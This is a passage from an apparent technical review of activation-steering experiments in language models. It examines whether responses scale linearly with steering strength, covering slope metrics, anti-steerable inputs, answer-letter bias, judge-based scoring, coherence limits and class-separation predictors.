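Tan and colleagues write that if steering works well, the curve should be "monotonic and increasing with high slope", but their score measures only the slope. The paper and its appendices give no R-squared, correlation or residuals for the fitted lines. They come closest to checking linearity in an appendix, where they recalculate the slopes over different ranges of λ and find that the overall trends hold. A straight line would have the same slope over every range. But the trends would also hold if every dataset's curve flattened by a similar proportion, so this result is better evidence that datasets can be compared by slope than that the curves are linear.

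*Why Steering Works* reports high R-squared values for log-odds against steering strength. For a difference-of-means vector in Gemma-2-9B, they are 0.89, 0.99 and 0.99 on three datasets. But these values measure the fit of the paper's own curve, which bends and has separate segments for positive and negative strengths. That curve can closely fit either a straight or a strongly curved response, so a high R-squared doesn't show that the response is linear.

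### Operating ranges and random vectors

A slope also needs a baseline, because any long enough vector changes the output somehow. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) varied the strength of persona vectors, which represent roles a model can play, and plotted the average sycophancy logit at each strength alongside results for ten random vectors. The effect of the random vectors also changed with strength, so persona vectors should be compared with random vectors at the same strength rather than with a flat line.

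On Gemma, vectors for critical roles had separated from random vectors by the time the strength reached 1,000, and the gap was widest at 2,000. On Qwen, the curves were steeper, and some conditions already produced degraded output at 500. The curves exclude the degraded settings, so they may miss a bend or reversal at higher strengths.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues found that slopes varied widely between inputs in every dataset, and some were negative. In datasets with a high median slope, such as one on accepting a change to a neutral goal, the slopes clustered around a single peak. Datasets with a low median more often had two clusters, as in the dataset on myopia (preferring smaller rewards sooner), and sometimes one cluster was below zero. In several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable.

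Braun instead calls an input anti-steerable if the logit difference is lower with the vector than without it. The two definitions can disagree. Suppose the readout rises from −3 to 0 in equal steps as λ goes from −1.5 to 0, then falls to −0.3 as λ rises to 1.5. The steerability slope is 0.9 because negative strengths lower the readout as intended, so the input is steerable under Tan and colleagues' definition. But every positive strength also lowers the readout, so the input is anti-steerable under Braun's. Braun's definition is the relevant one for someone who adds the vector but never subtracts it.

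The two-option format may help explain why the share of anti-steerable inputs can come close to half. Suppose the vector raised the logit of A relative to that of B by 1 on every prompt. A vector added just before the output matrix would have this kind of constant effect. The readout would rise by 1 when A was the answer showing the behaviour and fall by 1 when B was. Since Tan and colleagues shuffled the letters, the average slope would be zero and half the inputs would be anti-steerable.

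A positive average slope in this format is therefore possible only if later layers combine the vector with the information about which letter stands for which answer. Let s be the vector's effect on the behaviour and b its push towards a letter. The slope can then be written as s + b on inputs where the target answer has the favoured letter and s − b on the rest. If b exceeds s, steering moves half the inputs away from the target answer. For example, s = 0.5 and b = 1.5 give slopes of 2 and −1, the same mixture used as an example in earlier sections.

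### The effect of letters and answer words

Tan and colleagues tested for such a push by grouping the inputs by whether the target answer was labeled A or B and, where the answers were "Yes" and "No", by which of these was the target. Without bias, every group would have the same average slope. In many datasets the average slopes differed greatly between groups, although the inputs were balanced across them. Slopes tended to be higher when "Yes" was the target answer. Neither A nor B was easier to steer toward in general, but one was in individual datasets. The dataset on accepting a neutral goal was easier to steer when the target answer was B, and one on self-awareness when it was A.

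They call this steerability bias, to distinguish it from a model's ordinary preference for a letter. An ordinary preference adds a constant to the logit difference, which calibration can subtract. Steerability bias changes the slope, so subtracting a constant doesn't remove it, and shuffling the letters before extracting the vector didn't prevent it. In some datasets, letters and answer words explained a large share of the variation between inputs. In others, most of it was unexplained, so there are probably other causes.

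Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measure the same effect more cleanly in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. They asked models whether a proposed answer to a question was correct. They computed a difference of means between correct and incorrect cases from prompts that called for "Yes" or "No", then added this direction at an intermediate layer under three answer formats, for 14 combinations of model and dataset.

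| Answer that means "correct" / "incorrect" | Change in logit difference per unit of strength | Combinations with a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yes / No | 2.39 | 14 of 14 |
| A / B | 1.30 | 14 of 14 |
| B / A | 0.46 | 13 of 14 |

Random directions and directions computed from shuffled labels had essentially no effect, so the slopes reflect more than the size of the disturbance. But swapping the two letters cut the slope from 1.30 to 0.46. In the notation above, this corresponds to an effect of 0.88 on the judgement and a push of 0.42 towards the letter A. "Yes" and "No" gave a slope five times that of the format with the lowest slope, so two studies could report very different steerability for the same model and concept because they worded the answers differently.

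A linear classifier was much less sensitive to format than the slopes, which varied fivefold. When Jang and colleagues fitted a classifier to activations from the "Yes" or "No" prompts and applied it to the other formats, its area under the ROC curve was on average within 0.009 of the area for a classifier fitted directly to each format. They fitted the classifiers to the final layer but steered an earlier one, so the comparison isn't exact.

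### Transfer to new prompts

People will use steering vectors with prompts that differ from those used to extract them. To test this, Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." They placed these in the system prompt, where a developer sets general rules, or at the start of the user's message. In two of the four tests, they extracted the vector under an ordinary system prompt and applied it after a user message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the other two, the instructions used for extraction and testing conflicted. They rescaled all the vectors for a dataset to the same length so that a longer vector would not produce a higher slope.

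Datasets with higher slopes on the original prompts usually had higher slopes on the changed prompts too, with a Spearman correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. However, average slopes fell, particularly for Qwen. A rank correlation doesn't measure this drop, since it would be 1 even if every slope halved. The variance of slopes between inputs was less strongly correlated between original and changed prompts, at 0.535 for Llama and 0.341 for Qwen.

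The two models' slopes were also correlated, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.769 on the original prompts and 0.586 on changed ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Some datasets may contain clearer contrasts than others, or traits that are easier for any model to represent. A later section covers geometric predictors, which researchers use to try to identify high-slope datasets in advance.

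They also asked when a vector transfers well. For each change of prompt, they divided the transferred vector's slope by the slope of a vector extracted on the new prompts. This ratio was lower when the unsteered model's behavior differed more between the two prompts, but the relationship was weak, with correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. They left out cases where the newly extracted vector's slope was below 0.25, because dividing by a small slope mostly amplifies noise.

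A ratio of two slopes fully describes how steering transfers between settings only if both response curves are straight. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared steering effects in ordinary chat with those in the same model working as a tool-using agent, scoring generated text rather than logits. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the agent's response was stronger than the chat response at some strengths and weaker at others. The ratio at a single strength was therefore a poor measure of how steering had changed between the two settings.

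Tan and colleagues regard transfer as a test of the linear representation hypothesis. They argue that success on the original prompts shows only local linearity, which smooth functions have over a small enough range, whereas the hypothesis requires one direction to work everywhere. Transfer is a reasonable test of whether the direction is shared, but it doesn't test whether the response is proportional to steering strength, because a vector could transfer perfectly and have the same S-shaped response on every prompt.

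### Numbers as readouts

Two-option questions force a choice even when the underlying quantity is graded. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) instead steers quantities that a model states as numbers, such as a person's year of birth or a town's population, and tests whether the answers change monotonically with steering strength.

To find the directions, they asked a model about 1,000 well-known people or places for each property and recorded its answers and its activations at the name. They then used partial least squares regression, which finds directions in one set of data that vary together with another. Unlike principal component analysis, it uses the answers to choose the directions. In Llama 2 13B, a few directions together predicted the answers well for five of the six properties, with an R-squared of at least 0.79, but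 the R-squared for elevation was only 0.43.

For the steering test, the researchers edited activations along one direction at a time, at 80 different strengths. They had no principled way to choose the range of strengths, so they used the range that the training examples covered. Because each edit is added to the activation's existing value along that direction, the result can fall outside the values the model normally produces. They applied each edit in five neighbouring layers, at up to four tokens around the name, and read the model's one-word answer. The score was Spearman's correlation between strength and answer for 100 new people or places per property.

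The correlation was 0.90 for the start of a person's working life, 0.88 for elevation and 0.84 for year of birth, but 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. These correlations measure only the order of values, the same criterion Heinzerling and Inui use to define a monotonic representation. They state that the response for population is not linear.

The published answers for the philosopher Karl Popper, born in 1902, show how much following the order of the steering strengths can differ from changing in proportion to them. The table gives about half of the 21 listed strengths, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, for two of the birth-year directions.

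| Strength | Stated year, direction 5 | Stated year, direction 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1880 | 1815 |
| −0.8 | 1880 | 1888 |
| −0.6 | 1882 | 1619 |
| −0.4 | 1882 | 1619 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.2 | 1929 | 1902 |
| 0.4 | 1957 | 1932 |
| 0.6 | 1968 | 1932 |
| 0.8 | 2012 | 1941 |
| 1.0 | 2012 | 1941 |

Over all 21 strengths, direction 5 has a Spearman correlation of 0.98 and a Pearson correlation of 0.92 (R-squared 0.85). The year never falls as strength increases, but positive steering adds 110 years while negative steering removes only 22, and the response has long plateaus. Direction 1 has a Spearman correlation of 0.91, even though the answer for Popper's birth year drops to 1619 and then rises again to 1888. Its Pearson correlation is only 0.67, so a straight line explains less than half of the variance. The Spearman correlation ignores the size of the drop because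 it uses only ranks, and 1619 counts only as the lowest value.

The population of Zittau, a German town, is a more extreme case. Without steering, the model answered 40,000. The smallest positive step moved the answer to 10 million, and larger steps moved it to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world. The Spearman correlation was again 0.98. The jumps would remain on a log scale, which suits a quantity that spans so many orders of magnitude. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the plateaus come partly from how numbers are split into tokens and partly from numbers common in the training data. If so, a model's internal representation of a quantity could change more smoothly than its stated answer.

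The properties also ranked differently for decoding and steering. Elevation was the hardest property to predict from activations but among the most orderly to steer. Longitude and population were easy to predict, but their responses to steering were the least orderly. Part of this discrepancy arises because the predictions combined several directions while each edit used one, and because longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees. Still, the result does not support the idea that good decoding guarantees an orderly response to steering.

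The directions also affected properties other than the intended ones. Steering year of birth changed the stated year of death (Spearman correlation 0.68), which could be legitimate because lifespans are limited. Averaged over properties in Llama 2 13B, the correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53, so its directions may mostly have represented "larger number".

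*Don't Ask* (2026) measures how steering affects numbers that describe the model itself, such as a rating of its wellbeing. It steered along probe directions throughout 40 ten-turn conversations, at one negative strength, zero and one positive strength. In 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept, the ratings moved significantly in the expected direction. The statistical model let the slope vary between conversations instead of treating that variation as measurement noise. With three evenly spaced strengths, the slope depends only on the ratings at the two outer ones, so the result supports an effect with the expected sign but provides almost no evidence about whether the response is linear.

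When asked for a number, a steered model may stop giving a usable one. *Representation Without Control* (2026) steered the wagers of Gemma 3 4B at strengths from −50 to 150, along a direction that separates realized outcomes from unrealized ones. It found only weak control and warns that failures to parse malformed answers can produce misleading results. If these failures become more common at large strengths, the remaining answers are no longer a fair sample, and a curve through them could look straighter or more bent than the real response.

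### Political slant

A probe can detect a graded quantity such as political slant without steering producing ordered steps in it. In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), Tam trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, it separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an area under the ROC curve of 0.945. Tam then steered 150 prompts at strengths between 15 and 30% of the activation's length and described the results through examples. Some outputs clearly reversed, such as when praise of public health insurance became an attack on it. But steering in either direction produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. The examples suggest that steering has a causal effect, but showing that the effect is proportional to steering strength would require scores at several strengths.

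In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three 7-billion-parameter models to write as each of 552 US lawmakers. They trained probes on single attention heads, the components within a layer that carry information between tokens, to predict each lawmaker's position on a standard liberal-to-conservative scale based on voting records. The best probes reached Spearman correlations of about 0.85 on lawmakers held out of training.

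They used the probe weights as steering vectors, adding them at between 16 and 96 of the most predictive heads. At seven strengths from −30 to 30, the models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues, including abortion and immigration. GPT-4o rated each essay's slant on a seven-point scale. On a sample of 21 essays, its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten human raters (intraclass correlation 0.91). They stopped at 30 because fewer than 40% of responses were coherent beyond it.

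Average ratings became more conservative as the strength rose in all three models. With 64 or more heads steered, the correlation between strength and slant was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. If these are Pearson correlations, a straight line accounts for 37%, 16% and 15% of the variance. The correlations pool essays on nine issues, so the low figures don't mean that the responses were curved. They establish a trend, but a test of linearity would have to remove the differences between issues and then examine the residuals.

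Kim and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the probes. They cubed the lawmakers' scores, which preserves their order but changes the spacing between them, and trained new probes to predict the cubed scores. For Llama 2, the best Spearman correlation hardly changed, from 0.854 to 0.842, while R-squared dropped from 0.821 to 0.613. A high rank correlation is therefore weak evidence that a relationship is linear. They reported no equivalent check for the steering results.

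The effect of steering also depended on the layer in a way the probes did not predict. In Llama 2, heads with high probe scores appeared both before and after layer 22. Steering those in layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.540 between steering strength and the slant of the essays. Steering those from layer 22 onwards gave a correlation of −0.022, so changing the later heads did not shift the slant even though they carried the information.

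## Sweeps of steering strength in free text

For free text, the readout is usually a score from a judge, a large language model with a scoring rubric. Experimenters who need many thousands of scores often use a small text classifier instead, because it takes little compute. Either way, the response curve depends on both how the text changes with λ and how the grader's score changes with the text.

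Many experiments take their judge from Persona Vectors, a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2025 for extracting character traits such as sycophancy. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. The judge reads a question and an answer and produces one token, a number from 0 to 100. The score is the average of the numbers among the judge's 20 most likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A score of 50 can therefore mean that the judge found a moderate amount of the trait, or that it gave 0 and 100 equal probability. If the total probability of the numbers is less than 25%, the score is treated as missing.

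A 100-point scale is bounded, so if the score rises by b points per unit of steering strength λ, the response can stay linear for at most 100/b units. A stronger vector therefore has a shorter linear range, and the experimenter must space the strengths more closely to see it.

Sampling adds noise because a model that picks tokens at random gives different answers to the same prompt at the same strength. Jin and colleagues sample ten answers to each of ten questions. If single scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the mean of 100 independent answers would have a standard error of 3 points. But answers to the same question tend to be similar. If all ten answers to each question were identical, there would be only ten independent scores, and the standard error would be about 9.5 points.

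The text can also turn into gibberish before the trait reaches its ceiling, whereas a two-option question still yields two logits from a badly disrupted model. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), the text became gibberish at strengths beyond 0.4 in either direction. Milder side effects can distort the score too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering for compassion lengthened the answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at strengths of 4 and above, which gives a judge more compassionate phrases to find.

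### The rise and fall of trait expression

Bas and Novak (2025) compared the widest range of behaviours, in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours in five groups: persona archetypes such as pirates, personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, style cues such as double spacing, and public figures such as Marie Curie. They used difference-of-means vectors at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for expression of the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

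Trait expression rose to a peak at a low to moderate steering strength, then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest strengths. Most behaviours had a negative slope over the whole sweep, so a reader who saw only the slope would conclude that the vectors suppress the traits they are meant to add. Expression of a few formatting behaviours kept rising with strength, possibly because a judge can recognise formatting such as double spacing even in text that makes no sense.

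Bas and Novak rank the groups in two ways, and the rankings differ. In the sweep, archetypes and style cues reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined earlier. In the comparison with prompting, steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and misaligned behaviours (71.3 against 69.4), but much lower on archetypes (67.1 against 88.7). Public figures did worst in both rankings, and in the comparison they scored 51.4 with steering against 89.1 with prompting. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but cannot supply knowledge about a person. The results for public figures support this better than those for archetypes, which rank high only in the sweep. Steered answers also averaged only 49 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted ones, so many of the trait scores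 come from text too incoherent to be useful.

The position of the peak depends on the vector as well as the behaviour. For a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples did best at low strengths, and vectors built from more examples kept improving at higher ones.

Responses to steering strength can be more complex than a rise and fall. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits of a tool-using agent and found three patterns. Autonomy and deference grew smoothly until they suddenly collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate strengths, then settled into a different, stable behaviour at high ones. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration only suppressed the agent's habit of asking the user, without replacing it with another action at any strength.

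### Steering summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested steering on a practical task, summarizing texts that ranged from chat messages to scientific papers. They used thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and eleven steering strengths (0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2 and ±5), usually with 250 texts per strength. They scored the summaries mainly with word lists and small classifiers.

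Sentiment rose steadily with steering strength. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama on news articles, the average scores on a scale from −1 to 1 were −0.55, −0.30, −0.08, 0.20 and 0.79 at whole-number strengths from −2 to 2. Pearson's r is 0.98, although the last step is about twice as large as any other. Focus on a chosen topic changed little between strengths of −1 and 1, rose more clearly from 1 to 2 and dropped at 5.

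Steering could make the summaries easier or harder to read, but the two classifiers gave conflicting results for strong steering. In the same Llama model, one classifier's estimate of the US school grade fell from 12.6 without steering to 10.2 at λ = 1, then rose to 11.1 at λ = 2. The other classifier rated the summaries at λ = 2 as the simplest. Toxicity stayed near zero until the strength reached about 2, when the text was already breaking down. Negative steering could not reduce toxicity because there was almost none without steering.

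Braun and colleagues describe two stages of breakdown. First, the model invents facts that suit the steering. In one example, the unsteered summary reported that the public had criticised the airline Finnair over its flights near Ukraine, but at a sentiment strength of 1.5, the summary said the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". Then, at larger strengths, the model repeats words associated with the vector. Quality dropped substantially in all models beyond a strength of 2 in either direction. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, quality held up between −1.5 and 1.5 for sentiment but worsened above 1 for toxicity. Larger models tolerated stronger steering.

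Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries. It gave weaker control than steering in small models and about equal control in large ones. Combining the two worked best. With a matching prompt, a strength of 0.5 shifted sentiment by about 0.5 in Gemma 12B, while the same shift took a strength of roughly 1.5 without the prompt. These combined sweeps used a prompt for the property at positive strengths, a prompt for its opposite at negative strengths and a neutral prompt at zero. The combined curve therefore includes a change of prompt on each side of zero, so its slope doesn't measure the response to λ alone.

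### One curve, several verdicts

To check their classifiers, Braun and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate summaries for simplicity and fluency from 0 to 1. The average simplicity ratings at the eleven strengths from −5 to 5 were, in order, 0.02, 0.06, 0.14, 0.17, 0.41, 0.80, 0.94, 0.92, 0.94, 0.84 and 0.53. The table shows least-squares lines fitted to different parts of this curve.

| Strengths included | Slope | r |
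|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0.5 (steep rise) | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| −1 to 1 (fluency above 0.9) | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| −5 to 5 (whole sweep) | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 to 5 (plateau and fall) | −0.10 | −0.98 |

Depending on the range chosen, one could report from the same data that the vector gives almost perfectly linear control, that it gives mediocre control, or that it makes text more complicated in an almost perfectly linear way. The slope varies more than fivefold even among the four ranges where it is positive.

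The first row has the best fit because it covers the straightest-looking part of the curve, which one can choose only after seeing the curve. The second row uses a limit on fluency, which doesn't depend on the simplicity scores. Its r is 0.94, but the unsteered summaries already scored 0.80, so positive steering could raise the score by at most 0.20. The fitted line predicts a score of 1.05 at λ = 1, above the scale's maximum of 1.

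### Personality vectors

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports "strong linearity" for vectors that represent the two poles of each Big Five personality trait. For most vectors, judged scores on a personality questionnaire had a Pearson correlation above 0.9 with steering strengths from −1 to 2. The paper also gives trait scores on a 0 to 100 scale for open-ended answers. Four sets of these scores appear below with fitted slopes and correlations.

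| Vector | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | Slope | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 | 26.3 | 0.98 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 | 5.3 | 0.98 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 | 36.8 | 0.93 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 | 12.3 | 0.77 |

The careless vector has an r of 0.93 even though 81 of its 95.5 points come in a single step. At 81 points per unit, a straight rise from 0 to 100 would take only 1.2 units of λ, so strengths one unit apart are too coarse to distinguish a gradual response from an abrupt one. The self-interested vector has a higher r but little effect. The calm vector has the lowest r because the unsteered model is already about as calm as the scale allows.

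Blas, Jia and Ferrara chose the range of strengths more carefully in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026). They measured strength in units of half the distance between the two class means and raised it in whole-number steps until the answers lost fluency. For each combination of 13 models, five traits and two directions, they picked the layer and strength that gave the most extreme score, then tested ten evenly spaced strengths from zero up to that one. Of the 130 curves, 48% had an R-squared of at least 0.95, 89% at least 0.85 and 96% at least 0.75.

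The lower thresholds are easy to pass. With ten evenly spaced strengths, a straight-line fit gives an R-squared of 0.76 for a single jump halfway along and 0.93 for a parabola that starts out flat. The 48% is more informative, although ending each sweep at its most extreme score raises it by leaving out any later decline. It is still good evidence that many personality vectors act fairly evenly within the fluent range. The scores came from a classifier trained on the same statements that produced the vectors, and Blas and colleagues acknowledge that it measures style and favours text resembling those statements.

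### Setting the quality limit first

The choice of quality limit can also reverse a comparison between methods. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) fix a level of coherence, search for steering strengths that give coherence just above and below it, and interpolate the trait score. For a difference-of-means vector in Qwen2.5-7B, the average score for three traits was 74.8 at a coherence of 80, slightly better than the 71.6 from prompting. When they required the steered text to be as coherent as the prompted text, the vector's score fell to 34.8.

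Under the same coherence limit, steering can raise some traits much further than others. When Jin and colleagues required an average coherence of at least 75, an ordinary steering vector in Qwen3-8B raised sycophancy to 89.9 but the "evil" trait only to 3.3. Strengths that meet the limit on one set of questions may also fail to meet it on another. Their main method replaces the fixed vector with a small trained network that computes a shift for each activation. In Llama, the strengths chosen for this method on ten questions kept coherence above 75 on ten others for only one of three traits.

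Measures other than coherence are also worth using to limit steering strength. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), judged coherence and factual accuracy under steering correlated at about 0.3, so coherence accounted for only about 9% of the variance in accuracy. In Braun and colleagues' summaries, invented facts appeared before the repetition, so a coherence limit could easily miss them. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) instead discards any strength at which the model completes fewer than 80% of its tasks.

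Experimenters should choose the quality measure and its limit before looking at the trait scores. They then measure quality and the trait at every strength, including zero, and report the operating range, the unbroken interval around zero in which quality stays above the limit. A second sweep, with evenly spaced strengths inside that interval, gives the slope, r and the largest residual. The report should also plot the full sweep to show where the trait peaks and where the text fails. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a similar order for choosing a single strength, first excluding the strengths at which the model degenerates and then maximising the concept while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit.

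An operating range measured at one layer may not hold at another. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) applied the same list of strengths at layers 22 and 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model. The method scales strengths by activation length, so the shifts were about 2.5 times larger at layer 24, and coherence collapsed there.

### Whether a judge's scale can show linearity

A judge's scores rank texts, but the difference between 20 and 40 may not be the same amount of sycophancy as the difference between 60 and 80. Braun and colleagues' readability data illustrate the problem. By the judge's scores, 31%, 51% and 18% of the total change between λ = −1 and λ = 0.5 occurred in the three successive steps. By a classifier's scores, the shares were 11%, 61% and 28%. Both measures showed the text getting simpler at every step, and their correlations with λ were 0.99 and 0.97, but they differed in how evenly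 the change was spread across the steps.

Feng and colleagues repeated their scoring with judges from Anthropic and Google, and the scores for the careless vector differed by less than two points at every strength. This makes it unlikely that one judge's quirks caused the jump. But all three judges used the same rubric, so they could agree and still share the same uneven spacing between scores.

Average scores can also rise more gradually than the scores of individual answers. Jin and colleagues set their Llama controller to four levels of sycophancy, and the average scores on new questions were 10, 38, 61 and 78. For one question about smartphones, single answers at the same four settings scored 15, 83, 86 and 84. This is only one example, with one answer per setting, but nearly all of the increase came between the first and second settings.

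Judge scores can therefore support the claim that the average score is linear in λ for a particular rubric, set of questions and operating range, but they cannot show that the trait itself, or the model's internal representation of it, changes linearly. The claim about scores is more convincing if a second grader using a different scale produces a curve of the same shape and if neither curve comes close to the floor or ceiling of its scale.

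Users who want a particular level of a trait may not need a linear response. Jin and colleagues use isotonic regression, which fits a curve that can bend but never fall, and read off the strength for each target score. To make Llama's answers impolite at levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80, their controller needed strengths of 0.43, 0.61, 0.94 and 2.78. Going from 60 to 80 took about ten times as much added strength as going from 20 to 40. Across seven traits and three models, the average score on new questions was within about 5 to 6 points of the target, although only 56 of the 84 targets were reachable. With an ordinary steering vector in Qwen, the same calibration reached 9 of 12 targets, with an average error of 8.2 points.

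## Comparisons across behaviours: does separation of the classes predict steering?

A sweep of steering strength takes hundreds or thousands of runs for each behaviour, and some vectors have little effect. Experimenters could save a lot of work if they could predict which vectors will succeed from the activations that produce them, which are available before any steering. The obvious property to try is separation, the distance between the activations for the two opposite answers relative to the spread within each group. Taş and Wagner found better separation and a straighter response in one traffic model than in another, but that is a single comparison. Studies of language models have compared dozens of behaviours, but their outcomes are effect sizes, slopes and minimum effective strengths. They therefore test whether separation predicts how strongly a model responds to steering, not whether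 the response is straight.

### Agreement among the training pairs

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 of the two-option datasets that Tan and colleagues used. For each dataset, they built a difference-of-means vector at layer 13 from 250 pairs of prompts and tested it on 500 other prompts. The effect size is the change in the logit difference at λ = 1, and an input is anti-steerable if that change is negative.

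About a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun, whose thesis extends the analysis, reports mean effects of 2.12 to 3.15 for the six most steerable datasets, depending on how the training prompts were worded. In the six least steerable datasets, about half the inputs moved the wrong way.

The first predictor is directional agreement. Each training pair gives a difference Δᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, and the steering vector v is the mean of these differences. Agreement is the average cosine between Δᵢ and v. It is 1 if all the differences point the same way and near 0 if they point in unrelated directions.

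Braun also compares the average length of the differences with the length of v. The ratio can't be below 1, because averaging cancels whatever the pairs disagree about. It was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences had the same length L, the ratio would give the agreement exactly:

mean cosine = mean of (Δᵢ·v) / (L|v|) = |v|² / (L|v|) = |v| / L

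Ratios of 2 and 4 therefore correspond to agreements of about 0.5 and 0.25.

Agreement had a statistically significant Spearman correlation with the steerability rank, the mean effect size and the share of anti-steerable inputs. With 36 datasets, a correlation of about 0.33 is significant at the 5% level, so significance alone doesn't show that agreement predicts these measures accurately.

The correlation with effect size also arises partly from the length of v. When pairs disagree, v is shorter, and Braun adds it without rescaling, so at λ = 1 the activations change less for a dataset with low agreement. For small steps, the effect is proportional to the length of v, so halving v would halve the effect even if its direction were just as good. The share of anti-steerable inputs is better evidence, because shortening v doesn't reverse the sign of its effect when steps are small.

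### The discriminability index

The second predictor measures separation along the steering direction. One projects every training activation onto the line through the two class means, which turns each activation into a single number. The discriminability index d′ is the gap between the two groups of numbers divided by their typical spread:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the projected groups, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the impatient answers have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the patient answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, then d′ = 4/√2.5 = 2.53. Doubling every activation would double both the difference between the means and the standard deviations, so d′, unlike the length of v, does not depend on the scale of the activations.

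The two groups did not overlap along this line in the most steerable datasets, but they overlapped a good deal in the least steerable ones. Braun found that d′ correlated significantly with agreement and with the same three measures of steering success.

Separation plausibly predicts steering because, at λ = 1, steering shifts every patient activation by exactly the distance between the means. If both groups are normally distributed with equal spread and d′ is 4, the share of patient activations on the impatient side of the midpoint rises from 2% to 98%. If d′ is 1, the share rises only from 31% to 69%. This argument assumes that later layers determine the behaviour from an activation's position on the line, which the separation alone does not establish.

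### Why probing accuracy reaches a ceiling

If the groups are again assumed to be normal with equal spread, a classifier that splits the projected activations at the midpoint has an accuracy of Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The area under the ROC curve is Φ(d′/√2).

| d′ | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve | Expected errors in 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 0.760 | 309 |
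| 2 | 84.1% | 0.921 | 159 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 0.998 | 23 |
| 6 | 99.87% | 0.99999 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 1.000 | 0.03 |

Accuracy levels off as the classes separate. Raising d′ from 1 to 2 adds 15 percentage points, while raising it from 6 to 8 adds 0.13. On 1,000 held-out examples, behaviours with a d′ of 8 and 12 would almost certainly both score 100%. If most behaviours in a comparison are that easy to classify, their accuracies differ by one or two errors at most, and a correlation between accuracy and steering would mostly reflect which behaviours happened to produce those errors. The area under the ROC curve reaches its ceiling even sooner. Braun prefers d′ to measures of overlap because it keeps growing with the gap between the classes.

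Braun also projected the activations onto the directions learned by two classifiers, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis. Even a less steerable dataset showed little or no overlap between the classes along these directions, but its d′ was still lower than that of a highly steerable dataset.

Here the lack of overlap is almost guaranteed, because Braun projected the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers, and a classifier with 4,096 weights can fit so few examples almost perfectly. Discriminant analysis also divides by the spread within each class, which Sadeghi and Becker point out is zero in some directions when there are fewer examples than entries. All training examples of a class can then receive the same score, which makes d′ infinite for any behaviour, so any finite value depends on how the software handles the zero spread. This may be why d′ along the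 discriminant direction did not correlate significantly with d′ along the line between the means. Braun nevertheless concludes that separation predicts reliability whichever line one uses.

Reusing the training activations inflates d′ along the steering direction too. In an extreme case, with 4,096 independent entries of equal variance and 500 activations per class, randomly assigned labels would give a d′ of about √(2 × 4,096/500), or 4. The heavy overlap in the least steerable datasets shows that the real inflation was much smaller. Inflation can't create a correlation by itself, since Braun measured steering on separate prompts, but it can make the ranking of datasets less reliable. Projecting held-out activations would avoid the problem with almost no extra work.

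### What disagreement among pairs implies about linearity

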